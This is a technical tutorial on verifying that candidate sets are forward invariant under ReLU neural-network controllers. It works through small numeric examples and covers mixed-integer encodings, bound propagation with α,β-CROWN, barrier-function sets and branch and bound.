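# Checking that a set is invariant under a ReLU-controlled system with mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

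## What the check asks and why one step is enough

A forward invariant set is a region of states that a controlled system never leaves once it is inside. Control engineers use these sets to argue for safety, because a system that starts in an invariant set containing no dangerous states will never reach a dangerous state. The proof of invariance is often a short calculation for a linear controller but rarely for a neural network, so an engineer proposes a set and uses a program to try to prove that it is invariant.

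The two main candidates for checking networks built from ReLUs (units that turn an input z into max(0, z)) are mixed-integer programming and bound propagation. Mixed-integer programming rewrites the network exactly as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which an optimisation solver then searches. Bound propagation computes guaranteed upper and lower limits layer by layer, which is usually faster but less precise.

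The controller is normally finished before the check begins. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) consider a vendor who hands a trained controller to a certifying authority. The authority can't retrain the controller and has to judge it as it is.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant: a robot arm, say, or a pendulum on a cart. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds. At each time step the controller reads the state and returns an input u = π(x). This is state feedback, meaning that the input depends on the current state and on nothing else. The plant then moves to its next state, x⁺ = f(x, u). Putting the controller into the plant leaves a single map from each state to its successor,

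x⁺ = g(x) = f(x, π(x)),

and this map g is the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the same notation in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, a widely used program for proving bounds on neural networks.

Every later step uses the fact that the ReLU network inside π is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of affine pieces that agree where they meet. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and replaces negative entries with zero; the output layer only multiplies and adds. If we fix whether each neuron is on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the network becomes an affine function, a matrix times x plus a constant. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, call such a choice an activation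 pattern and show that each pattern corresponds to a region of the state space with flat sides. If the plant is also affine, g is piecewise affine too.

The number of patches makes the check difficult. N hidden neurons allow up to 2^N patterns, which is about 10^15 for 50 neurons. Many of those patterns match no state, but finding out which ones is part of the work. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) describes how mixed-integer programming handles this, using one binary variable per neuron to record which piece is active.

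### A running example

A system with one state and two neurons is enough to show most of what can happen. Take the plant

x⁺ = 3x + u,

which triples its state at every step if nobody intervenes, and the controller

u = −2.5·ReLU(x) + 2.5·ReLU(−x).

The candidate set, the set whose invariance is in question, is the interval S = [−1, 1].

For x ≥ 0, the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0, so u = −2.5x. For x < 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x, so u = 2.5·(−x) = −2.5x. The network therefore computes u = −2.5x for every x, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 3x − 2.5x = 0.5x. The successors of S fill the interval [−0.5, 0.5], which is well inside S, so S is invariant.

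A person sees this immediately because the two halves of the network fit together neatly. A program has to compute the 0.5 from two neurons, four conceivable activation patterns and a plant that acts in the opposite direction. How close each method gets to 0.5 is a fair first measure of its accuracy.

The variant changes the output weights to −1.9 and 1.9, so the network computes −1.9x and the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x. The state 1 then has the successor 1.1, which lies outside S, so S is not invariant. Only states with |x| above 1/1.1, or about 0.91, leave S in one step. In general, output weights of −w and w give x⁺ = (3 − w)x, and S is invariant exactly when w lies between 2 and 4.

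The variant also shows the difference between forward invariance and controlled invariance. A set is *controlled* invariant if, at each of its states, some permitted input would keep the successor in the set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) is about finding the largest such set. If the actuator can deliver any u between −2.5 and 2.5, S is controlled invariant in both the original example and the variant, since the input −2.5x is available in both. The variant's controller doesn't apply that input, and forward invariance concerns the inputs that the given controller applies. Terminology varies in the literature. Karg and Lucia write "control-invariant" for a set that a fixed network keeps invariant, and many authors write "positively invariant" for what is here called forward invariant.

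### From one step to all of them

The definition is short. S is forward invariant if

g(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ S.

The condition covers only one time step, but by induction it guarantees that the state stays in S at all future steps. Suppose the condition holds and the system starts at some x₀ in S. Then x₁ = g(x₀) is in S. Whenever x_k is in S, the condition implies that x_{k+1} = g(x_k) is also in S, so x_k is in S for every k. Song and colleagues, who define invariance by the whole future trajectory, prove this in one line by treating the state after one step as a new initial state and repeating the argument.

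Conversely, if every trajectory from S stays in S forever, then its first step stays in S. The one-step condition is therefore equivalent to staying in S for all time, so checking one step is enough. *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Horváth, Song and Terlaky, 2016) uses the one-step condition as its definition of invariance for discrete time.

The check resembles how computer scientists prove something about a program loop that may run for any number of rounds. They find a property that each round preserves, called an inductive invariant. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) draws the same analogy.

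The induction needs the condition to hold at every state of S, including states that the system may never visit in practice, because all we know about x_k is that it lies in S. It also needs the same g at every step. If the plant drifts or a gust of wind pushes it, the check has to cover every map that might apply.

An alternative to the invariance check is to compute the set of states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on, and confirm that none of these sets contains a dangerous state. But computing a hundred steps covers only a hundred steps of operation. The exact reachable sets are also usually too hard to compute, so each step uses a somewhat larger set of simple shape, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes how these errors accumulate over time, which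 is known as the wrapping effect. An invariance check avoids this accumulation because it makes its approximation error only once.

The check can succeed only if the set is well chosen. Take a system in the plane that rotates its state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step and shrinks it by a tenth. Every trajectory spirals in to the origin, but the square with sides from −1 to 1 is not invariant, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), above the top edge. A disc centred at the origin would have passed. When the check correctly rejects a set, it shows that this set can't serve as a proof of safety, but the system may still be safe.

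### What safety needs besides invariance

An invariant set can still contain unsafe states. The set of all states, for example, is always invariant. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), which works in continuous time, lists three conditions that a set must meet to guarantee safety: it contains every state from which the system may start, it contains no unsafe state, and it is invariant. The first two conditions don't involve the network and only compare one set with another, which is easy for simple shapes.

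Because real actuators have limits, the inputs must be checked too. A motor has a maximum torque, and if the network's output exceeds it, the plant receives an input other than π(x) and the g in the proof is the wrong map. Karg and Lucia's definition therefore requires both that the successors of all states in the set lie in the set and that all inputs the network produces there are permitted.

They also show how to guarantee the second part by construction. If the permitted inputs form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each component, two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network can clip its output to those limits. Outputs already within the limits pass through unchanged, and the result is still a ReLU network, so the same checking methods apply.

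Clipping changes the closed loop, so the invariance check has to run on the clipped network. In the running example, the controller outputs values between −2.5 and 2.5 on S. If the actuator limits are ±2, the state 1 receives u = −2 and moves to 3 − 2 = 1, so S is still invariant, but with no margin. If the limits are ±1.5, the state 1 moves to 1.5, which is outside S, so S is no longer invariant. Retraining the controller can't fix this, because no permitted input keeps the next state in S.

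The induction also covers only the instants at which the controller acts, but a physical plant keeps moving between them. Song and colleagues therefore enlarge the invariant set by a bound on how far the plant can stray between two samples, and require the enlarged set to avoid the unsafe states.

### Why the boundary is not enough

In continuous time, checking the boundary of a closed set is enough to establish invariance, because the state moves along an unbroken path and has to cross the boundary to leave. This is Nagumo's theorem of 1942, which *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* states informally: a closed set is invariant if and only if, at each boundary point, the direction of motion points into the set or runs tangent to it. The theorem requires the equations to have unique solutions.

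In discrete time the state jumps, and it can jump from deep inside the set to a point outside without ever landing on the boundary. Horváth and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Blanchini, that Nagumo's theorem does not extend to discrete systems. One line of arithmetic shows why. Let

x⁺ = 1.5·(1 − |x|) on S = [−1, 1].

Every state with |x| below 1/3 leaves S in one step. The centre, 0, for example, maps to 1.5. A test of only the boundary would miss this, because the boundary points −1 and 1 both map to 0, which is inside S.

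A ReLU controller can produce this closed loop. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it results from the plant x⁺ = u with the controller u = 1.5 − 1.5·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(−x). This controller has the same two neurons as the running example, with different output weights and a bias.

*Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011) notes that boundary conditions of Nagumo's type suffice for linear discrete-time systems, though not for discrete-time systems in general. When the set is convex and bounded, this follows because every interior point lies on a line segment between two boundary points. An affine map sends that segment to another segment, and if the new segment's endpoints are in the set, convexity ensures that the rest of it is too. We could therefore verify the running example by checking only the endpoints of S, but only if we already knew that its network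 is affine on S.

For a piecewise affine loop, the argument holds on each patch separately. The extreme successors of a patch occur at its corners, so it would be enough to test the corners of all the patches within S. In the counterexample, the corner that matters is the kink at 0. With 2^N possible patterns, listing the corners is infeasible for any sizeable network, but mixed-integer solvers and bound propagation can both settle the question without listing them all.

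Testing random states can refute invariance, since one state that leaves S is enough, but cannot prove it. In the variant with weight 1.9, about 9 percent of the states in S leave in one step, and ten random states have a 39 percent chance of missing all of them. With weight 1.99, where x⁺ = 1.01x, about 1 percent leave, and a hundred random states miss them all about 37 percent of the time. Drgoňa and colleagues, reviewing methods that estimate invariant sets from samples, find that guaranteeing the estimated set is invariant is generally difficult, even when the guarantee only has to hold with high probability.

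### Three verdicts

A checker can therefore end in one of three ways. Li and colleagues' tool labels them "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

*Verified* means that the checker has proved that every state in S has its successor in S. *Falsified* means that it has found a witness, a state in S whose successor lies outside S. For the variant, x = 1 is a witness because its successor, 3 − 1.9 = 1.1, is outside S. *Unknown* means that the checker has found neither a proof nor a witness.

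The tool by Li and colleagues usually starts by searching for a witness to a violation. It takes many states at once, shifts each one in the direction that most worsens the violation, and moves it back into the permitted region whenever it leaves. If this search finds nothing, the tool makes a single pass of bound propagation over the whole region, which may already prove the property. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller parts and bounds each one, still searching for witnesses. It keeps splitting until the bounds prove the property on every part or it finds a witness. If the time limit runs out first, the verdict is unknown.

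A checker is *sound* if it never passes a set that is not invariant, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches the right verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness takes more computation, and a complete method with a time limit can still stop without a verdict.

A *false failure* occurs when a check does not certify a set that is in fact invariant. Suppose a sound checker can prove only that no successor in the running example exceeds 1.2. This bound is correct, since the largest successor is 0.5, but 1.2 lies outside S, so the checker cannot certify S even though S is invariant. The value 1.2 is not a witness against invariance either, because no state in S has that successor.

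Song and colleagues' method, which searches for an invariant set and checks the result with α,β-CROWN, reports "failure" whether the tool returns false or unknown. That is reasonable for their purpose, because neither result is a proof. But an engineer deciding whether to discard a controller needs to know which result it was. A witness rules out the candidate set, while an unknown may need only tighter bounds or another hour of computation.

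## Writing the candidate set as conditions a solver can check

Checking invariance with a solver requires writing "every state in S has its successor in S" as inequalities, and the way to do that depends on the shape of S. Most candidate sets are either polytopes, which have flat sides, or sublevel sets, which contain the states where some function is below a threshold.

### One maximization per facet

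A polytope is a set of the form

S = {x : Cx ≤ d}.

Row i of the matrix C and entry i of the vector d together give one linear inequality, cᵢᵀx ≤ dᵢ, which is a facet of the polytope. Suppose S is bounded and has r facets. A successor g(x) lies in S when it satisfies all r inequalities, so S is forward invariant exactly when

cᵢᵀg(x) ≤ dᵢ for every x in S and every i.

We can take the facets one at a time and run through all the states for each. The numbers cᵢᵀg(x) are all at most dᵢ exactly when the largest of them is, and a largest one exists because S is closed and bounded and g is continuous. So S is invariant exactly when

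max over x in S of cᵢᵀg(x) ≤ dᵢ, for i = 1, …, r.

Each maximization finds how far the successors reach in one direction, and dᵢ minus the maximum is the margin of that facet. In the running example, the interval [−1, 1] has two facets, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. With x⁺ = 0.5x, both maxima are 0.5, so each facet has a margin of 0.5. In the variant with x⁺ = 1.1x, both maxima are 1.1, and the states that attain them, 1 and −1, are witnesses that the interval is not invariant.

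A solver rarely has to find the exact maximum of cᵢᵀg(x) over S. An upper bound no larger than dᵢ for every facet proves that S is invariant, and a single state x in S with cᵢᵀg(x) > dᵢ for some facet proves that it is not.

Li and colleagues point out that the interface of α,β-CROWN accepts only strict inequalities on outputs. This is a problem when the margin is exactly zero. With output weights of −2 and 2, the running example becomes x⁺ = x, so S is invariant, but the strict condition x⁺ < 1 is false at x = 1.

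### What boxes cost

A box gives each state variable its own lower and upper limit, so in n dimensions it has 2n facets. Boxes are the only input regions that α,β-CROWN accepts, although the output condition may be any polytope. If S is a box, the query can therefore use S directly as the input region and its 2n facets as the output conditions.

But a system can be stable and still have no invariant box. One example is again the system in the plane that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. The successors of a box with positive half-widths a and b spread over a half-width of 0.636(a + b) in both directions, since 0.9·cos 45° is about 0.636. Invariance would need 0.636(a + b) ≤ a and 0.636(a + b) ≤ b. Adding the two gives 1.27(a + b) ≤ a + b, which is impossible, so no box is invariant, whatever its proportions.

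Cutting the corners off the square solves the problem. The regular octagon given by

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ √2, |x₁ − x₂| ≤ √2

maps onto itself under a turn of 45 degrees, and the shrinking then pulls every side inwards. All eight facets pass with a tenth of dᵢ to spare.

A mixed-integer solver can take the octagon's inequalities directly as extra linear constraints on x. For a verifier that accepts only boxes, we have to enclose the octagon in the square [−1, 1]² and check that, for every x in the square, either x is outside the octagon or g(x) is inside it. Curved sets need to be handled the same way.

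### Sublevel sets inside a box

Let B be a box and V a function that assigns a number to each state. The sublevel set is

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

With V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and a large enough box, S is a disc. V may also be a neural network. V often comes from a stability proof, where engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium (the state where the system rests), is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

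Invariance says that if x is in S, then g(x) is in S. An "if … then" statement is true when its first half is false or its second half is true. For a state x in B, being outside S means V(x) ≥ ρ. For the successor, being inside S means V(g(x)) < ρ and g(x) in B. So S is forward invariant exactly when every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) < ρ and g(x) in B].

The next state must also lie in B, because V may fall below ρ again outside the box. A trajectory that jumps there has left S even though V is low, and the check doesn't cover what happens to it next.

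Li and colleagues use a stronger condition for discrete-time systems. For some κ > 0, every x in B must satisfy

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) in B].

This condition implies invariance, because V(x) < ρ then gives V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ. Each step also multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so every trajectory from S converges to the equilibrium. Every smaller sublevel set is invariant too, whereas the invariance-only condition covers only the threshold ρ. They require the decrease only on S. Proving it on the whole box and then looking for an invariant set inside would be simpler, but they warn that this is likely to fail even when a valid V exists.

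### Why the decrease has no slack at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium x\*, V(x\*) = 0 and g(x\*) = x\*, so both sides of the decrease condition are zero. The condition has no slack at x\* and very little near it. In the running example, with V(x) = x², ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1, V(g(x)) = 0.25x² and the condition allows up to 0.9x². The slack is therefore 0.65x², which is 0.0065 at x = 0.1 and 0.000065 at x = 0.01. A verifier that overestimates the maximum of V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) by any amount can't prove the condition on a region that contains 0.

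The invariance-only condition requires V(g(x)) < 1. On S, V(g(x)) is at most 0.25, so the slack is at least 0.75. The slack is largest at the equilibrium, where the decrease condition has no slack.

The decrease condition can also fail for an invariant set. With a small bias added to the controller, u = −2.5x + 0.1 and x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1. The successors of the interval from −1 to 1 lie between −0.4 and 0.6, so the interval is still invariant. But V rises from 0 to 0.01 at x = 0, because the equilibrium is now at 0.2. A V centred on 0.2 would decrease, but choosing it requires knowing the equilibrium exactly, and the equilibrium under a trained network need not be a round number.

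Li and colleagues handle the equilibrium by letting V exceed its allowed value by a small tolerance ε. The set remains invariant as long as ε ≤ κρ, since then V(g(x)) < (1 − κ)ρ + ε ≤ ρ. However, the proof no longer guarantees exact convergence, only that V eventually settles at or below ε/κ. This bound is 0.00001 in their code example, where κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001. With κ = 0, the same tolerance could let V rise by almost ε at every step until the state leaves S.

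Another option is to require the decrease only in a band around an inner set. Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu (2026), in *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains*, do this with a learned function, but they choose the inputs instead of checking a given controller. They also check the band only on a grid of points, which doesn't prove that the decrease holds throughout it. For a given controller in discrete time, every state x in the inner set must still satisfy V(g(x)) < ρ and g(x) in B, because a single step could otherwise take the state past the band.

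If only safety matters, the invariance-only condition is better to check because it holds more often and is far easier to prove near the equilibrium.

### How "and" and "or" reach the verifier

α,β-CROWN's basic task is to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. Li and colleagues explain how it builds longer statements from these. It proves conditions joined by "and" separately. For alternatives joined by "or", it computes bounds for all of them together and accepts a region once one alternative holds throughout it. A formula that mixes the two must first be converted to conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause uses only "or".

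For the invariance-only condition we get there by attaching "V(x) ≥ ρ" to each requirement on the successor:

- V(x) ≥ ρ or V(g(x)) < ρ;
- for each of the 2n sides of B, V(x) ≥ ρ or g(x) is on the inner side.

That makes 2n + 1 clauses, or 13 for a system with six states. The decrease condition has the same number, with V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) in the first clause.

A clause can be true at every state of a region even if neither alternative is true throughout it. Suppose x⁺ = 0.95x, V(x) = x² and ρ = 1. For states from 0.9 to 1.1, V(x) ranges from 0.81 to 1.21, so the first alternative fails for some of them. V(g(x)) ranges from about 0.73 to 1.09, so the second fails for others. If the verifier splits the region at 1, the lower half satisfies V(g(x)) < 1 and the upper half satisfies V(x) ≥ 1. So even with perfect bounds, the verifier may have to split regions along the edge of a curved set,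 using smaller pieces where the margin is smaller.

### Sets from a learned barrier function

A barrier function h marks out a set by its sign: S contains the states with h(x) ≤ 0. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, start from the condition

h(g(x)) ≤ γh(x) for every x with h(x) ≤ 0,

where γ ≥ 0. With γ = 0 this is the invariance-only condition again. To see what a larger γ does, write h(x) = V(x) − ρ. The condition becomes

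V(g(x)) ≤ γV(x) + (1 − γ)ρ,

which leaves a slack of (1 − γ)ρ at the equilibrium. At γ = 1 the slack is gone and V may not increase at all. For γ between 0 and 1, V may rise, but only part of the way towards ρ in a single step.

When h is a neural network trained on examples, the set where h ≤ 0 may include unsafe states and consist of several separate pieces. An engineer would like to keep only one safe piece, but in discrete time a trajectory can jump from one piece to another, with h ≤ 0 both before and after the jump. Vaisi and colleagues therefore also require h to be positive at every successor outside the chosen piece. The main condition requires h ≤ 0 at all successors, so together the two conditions ensure that every successor stays in the chosen piece.

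Their program first splits the safe region into boxes and uses CROWN, the bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN extends, to find the boxes where h(g(x)) ≤ 0. In the second stage, it traces one connected piece of the set h ≤ 0 and confirms that it stays within those boxes. This stage requires h to have only one hidden layer, so that a few hyperplanes, one per neuron, divide the state space into regions where h is affine. The program moves between neighbouring regions by solving small linear programs. Finally, it bounds how far successor states can travel and checks that h is positive everywhere else within that distance.

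They tried this on a pendulum with two states and a bicycle with three, each with a five-neuron ReLU controller. The barrier networks had 20 neurons for the pendulum and 10 for the bicycle. On a 2020 laptop the two stages took 1.2 and 8.27 seconds for the pendulum, and 9.52 and 8.76 seconds for the bicycle, and both runs certified a set. However, the computation in the tracing stage grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of states. The plant in these proofs is also a ReLU network, which they fitted to 2,000 samples of the true equations. The certified sets are invariant for that model, but the proofs don't bound how far the real pendulum or bicycle departs from it.

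### Finding coordinates in which a box fits

Song and colleagues keep the box and change the coordinates instead. They train an invertible neural network T, which gives every state x a new description z = T(x) and can always recover x from z. In the new coordinates the closed loop is

z⁺ = T(g(T⁻¹(z))).

They fix the box [−1, 1]ⁿ in advance and adjust T until that box looks invariant. Then α,β-CROWN checks it.

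If the box is invariant in the new coordinates, the set of states that T sends into it is invariant in the old ones. For any state x in that set, z = T(x) lies in the box, so z⁺ does too. Since z⁺ = T(g(x)), g(x) is also in the set. This argument works for any invertible T, so a poorly trained T may make the check fail but can't make it pass when the set isn't invariant.

An earlier method by Harapanahalli and colleagues could verify parallelotopes, which are boxes skewed by a linear change of coordinates. Song and colleagues point out that it checks a set someone supplies but offers no way to find another if that one fails. Their own training searches for a set by following each sampled state for three steps and penalising the largest distance by which it leaves a slightly shrunken box. The samples include random states from the interior and the boundary, states that a gradient search picks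 because they stray far, and difficult boundary states from earlier rounds. A further penalty pulls the centre of the set towards a point that domain experts prefer.

They tested 45 controllers, all trained by reinforcement learning: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 5 for PVTOL, a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in a plane. Each pendulum and cart controller has 128 neurons, and each PVTOL controller has 24. The method certified a set for every controller. The table compares the areas or volumes of these sets, which they estimated by random sampling, with the size of a box that the experts would have liked.

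| System | States | Certified | Preferred size | Sizes found | Share of preferred size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 1.800 | 0.929 to 1.308 | 52% to 73% |
| Cart pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.896 | 0.033 to 1.348 | 3.7% to 150% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 5 of 5 | 51.2 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

These results may not be about ReLU controllers. The paper gives the activation function only as "SB3 default", and the software library Stable-Baselines3 (SB3) defaults to tanh for some algorithms and ReLU for others.

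The comparison method certified none of the 45, but I would give that comparison little weight because the method normally trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together, and Song and colleagues had to freeze the controller to use it here. Testing an ordinary box, or a skewed one, in the original coordinates would have been more informative. They report neither, so we don't know how many of the 45 needed a learned change of coordinates.

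The PVTOL sets are by far the smallest. Along five of the six state variables, their median width is between 51 and 119 percent of the preferred width, and along the sixth it is 18 percent. A box with these six median widths would have a volume of about 4.2, but the median set has a volume of only 0.012, about 0.3 percent of the box. An ellipsoid lined up with the axes would fill 8 percent. The sets must therefore be thin and slanted or curved, and an engineer who looked only at the widths would badly overestimate how many starting states they cover.

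Song and colleagues suggest that the PVTOL sets may be small because they are strongly nonlinear, while the preferred region is a box. The training may also contribute, because its loss has no term that rewards volume. Nobody knows the largest invariant set for these controllers, so 0.02 percent of the preferred region's size could be a poor result or close to the best possible.

The loss also doesn't keep the set away from unsafe states. Where the safe region is a box, Song and colleagues propose using it as the preferred region, but the penalty only acts on the set's centre, so the set can extend beyond the safe region. In the cart-pole tests, the widest set spans 3.0 in the cart's position, while the preferred region spans 0.7. A certifying authority would therefore also need a proof that T⁻¹(z) is safe for every z in the box that T⁻¹ maps onto the set. If the safe region has flat sides,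 this again takes one maximization per facet, with T⁻¹ in place of g.

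## Encoding the ReLU controller exactly with mixed-integer constraints

For a polytope S, checking invariance requires maximizing cᵀg(x) over S once for each facet. If the controller and the plant were both linear, each maximization would be a linear program, which can be solved quickly even with thousands of variables. A ReLU network isn't linear, but each neuron has only two modes, on and off. Mixed-integer solvers can handle variables restricted to 0 or 1, and one such variable per neuron is enough to represent the network exactly.

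### One neuron, four inequalities

Let y be the number that enters a neuron and z = max(0, y) the number that leaves it. Suppose we have pre-activation bounds, two numbers with l ≤ y ≤ u for every state in S. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be on for some states in S and off for others. The encoding adds a binary variable δ and requires

z ≥ 0,

z ≥ y,

z ≤ uδ,

z ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

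With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ y. Together with z ≥ y this gives z = y, so y ≥ 0 because z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes z ≤ u, which holds because u is a valid upper bound. With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0 this gives z = 0, so y ≤ 0 because z ≥ y. The last inequality becomes 0 ≤ y − l, which holds because l is a valid lower bound.

So every solution is a true input-output pair of the neuron. Every true pair is also a solution, with δ = 1 for positive y and δ = 0 for negative y. At y = 0, either value of δ works and gives z = 0. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to whole networks, provided all the bounds are valid on the region.

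A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and z = y. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0.

Modellers call this a big-M encoding because many of them use one large constant M in place of both −l and u. Karg and Lucia do so, and require M to be larger than the largest output of any neuron. But M must also be at least as large as the absolute value of the most negative input. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + v with the controller v = −ReLU(x − 0.8) on S = [−1, 1]. The neuron's output never exceeds 0.2, so M = 0.25 meets their condition. But for any x below 0.55, the neuron's input is below −0.25, and neither value of δ satisfies the constraints. The solver therefore considers only states from 0.55 to 1, whose successors lie between 0.605 and 0.9, and finds no violation at either facet. It misses the state −1, which moves to −1.1, outside S. The check can thus certify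 a set that isn't invariant if M is too small. Making M too large slows the search and can cause numerical instability, as Schwan, Jones and Kuhn warn in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

### The program for one facet

Stacking the layers and adding a linear plant gives the full program. Since u now stands for upper bounds, v denotes the plant's input. For the facet cᵀx ≤ d of the polytope S, with L hidden layers in the network, the solver maximizes cᵀx⁺ subject to

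- x in S, written as the linear inequalities of all the facets;
- z₀ = x;
- yₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ for each hidden layer k = 1, …, L;
- zₖ ≥ 0, zₖ ≥ yₖ, zₖ ≤ uₖδₖ and zₖ ≤ yₖ − lₖ(1 − δₖ) for each neuron in layer k, with δₖ equal to 0 or 1;
- v = W_{L+1}z_L + b_{L+1};
- x⁺ = Ax + Bv.

If the maximum exceeds d, the x that attains it is a witness, subject to the solver's numerical tolerances. The programs for different facets differ only in the objective, so the pre-activation bounds need to be computed only once.

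Stacking layers keeps the encoding exact because each layer's output variables are the next layer's input variables. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn prove this for any chain of functions that each have an exact encoding.

The plant may also be piecewise affine, like a robot leg that obeys one linear law in the air and another on the ground. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) gives each piece its own binary variable and requires exactly one of them to be 1. A large constant switches off the equations of the other pieces. *ShardNet* encodes the controller's neurons with the same four inequalities as above and takes the bounds l and u from CROWN.

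### An early case study

Karg and Lucia stated this program for linear plants in 2020 and tried it on a system with two states and one input limited to ±1. They trained a controller with one hidden layer of ten neurons to imitate model predictive control, which picks each input by optimizing over a forecast of the next few steps. The clipping layers add two neurons, so each program has at most 12 binary variables. The check takes one program for each of the candidate set's ten facets. All ten maxima stayed within their limits. Because clipping enforces the input limits, this proved the set invariant.

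To check whether every trajectory from the set also converges to the equilibrium, they chained six copies of the closed loop in one program, which takes up to 72 binary variables. This showed that after six steps every state is in a small region where the network acts as a stabilizing linear controller. They had adjusted the network's last layer before the check to make this true, because with the original trained network the system settled slightly away from the equilibrium.

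Karg and Lucia call the plant a double integrator, which is a mass pushed along a line, and give a sampling time of 0.1 seconds. But the matrices they print rotate the state by one radian per step, as an undamped oscillator would. This doesn't affect the method, but anyone who rebuilds the example from its description will get a different system. They also give no solve times, so the case study shows that the program works on a small network but not how long the program takes to solve.

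### Branch and bound on the running example

A mixed-integer solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. The resulting linear program is called the linear relaxation. Its optimum can't be below the true maximum, because the relaxation still allows every feasible point of the original program.

In the running example, neuron 1 receives x and neuron 2 receives −x, so both have l = −1 and u = 1. The facet x ≤ 1 asks for the largest value of

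x⁺ = 3x − 2.5z₁ + 2.5z₂.

When δ may be fractional, the two upper limits on z leave the most room where they are equal, at δ = (y − l)/(u − l). There they give z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l). So z₁ can lie anywhere from max(0, x) to (1 + x)/2, and z₂ anywhere from max(0, −x) to (1 − x)/2. The largest x⁺ combines the smallest z₁ with the largest z₂. For x ≥ 0 that gives

3x − 2.5x + 1.25(1 − x) = 1.25 − 0.75x,

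and for x < 0 it gives 1.25 + 1.75x. Both are largest at x = 0, so the relaxed program returns 1.25. Neuron 2 is then half on, with an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. The true maximum is 0.5, but 1.25 exceeds the limit of 1, so the relaxation alone can't certify the set.

If a constant of 10 replaces the true bounds, the upper limit on z₂ becomes (10 − x)/2 and the relaxed program returns 12.5. The encoding is still exact, but the search starts from a bound that is ten times as loose.

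To close the gap, the solver branches. It picks a neuron, makes one copy of the problem with δ = 1 and one with δ = 0, and bounds each copy separately. The table shows the result of starting with neuron 1 and using the true bounds.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | States left | Upper bound on x⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | −1 to 1 | 1.25 |
| on | free | 0 to 1 | 1.25 |
| off | free | −1 to 0 | 1.25 |
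| on | off | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

Branching on neuron 1 does not improve the bound, because both halves still contain x = 0, where the relaxation of neuron 2 is loosest. Once both neurons are fixed, the largest bound is 0.5, which is exact.

Branching on neuron 2 first would have been quicker. Fixing it on leaves x ≤ 0 and a bound of 0, and fixing it off leaves x ≥ 0 and a bound of 0.5, so one branching is enough. For this facet, only an overestimate of z₂ can raise x⁺, and neuron 1 is already at its true value. The roles are reversed for the opposite facet, −x ≤ 1. A solver that branches on fractional variables would pick neuron 2 here because only its binary variable is fractional.

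Updating the pre-activation bounds after each branching can also reduce the number of branchings. Once neuron 1 is on, x lies between 0 and 1, so the input of neuron 2 lies between −1 and 0. Neuron 2 is then always off, and the bound drops to 0.5 without a second branching.

The solver tracks the best feasible value found so far and the highest upper bound among the parts of the search it hasn't settled. An ordinary optimization continues until the two meet, but an invariance check can stop as soon as the upper bound falls to d or below or the best feasible value exceeds d. In the variant with output weights −1.9 and 1.9, the first relaxation has its optimum at x = 1, with neuron 1 fully on and neuron 2 fully off. This is a real state with successor 1.1, so the solver finds a witness without branching.

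### How the search grows

Each unstable neuron can double the number of parts, so a network with k unstable neurons can need up to 2^k parts. No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, since exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Ideally, most parts can be discarded early, either because their bound is already below d or because no state in S matches their pattern.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn measured solve times with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on a workstation with 32 threads and found that they rise exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of neurons per layer. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that even Gurobi generally fails to produce accurate bounds when there are hundreds of unstable neurons.

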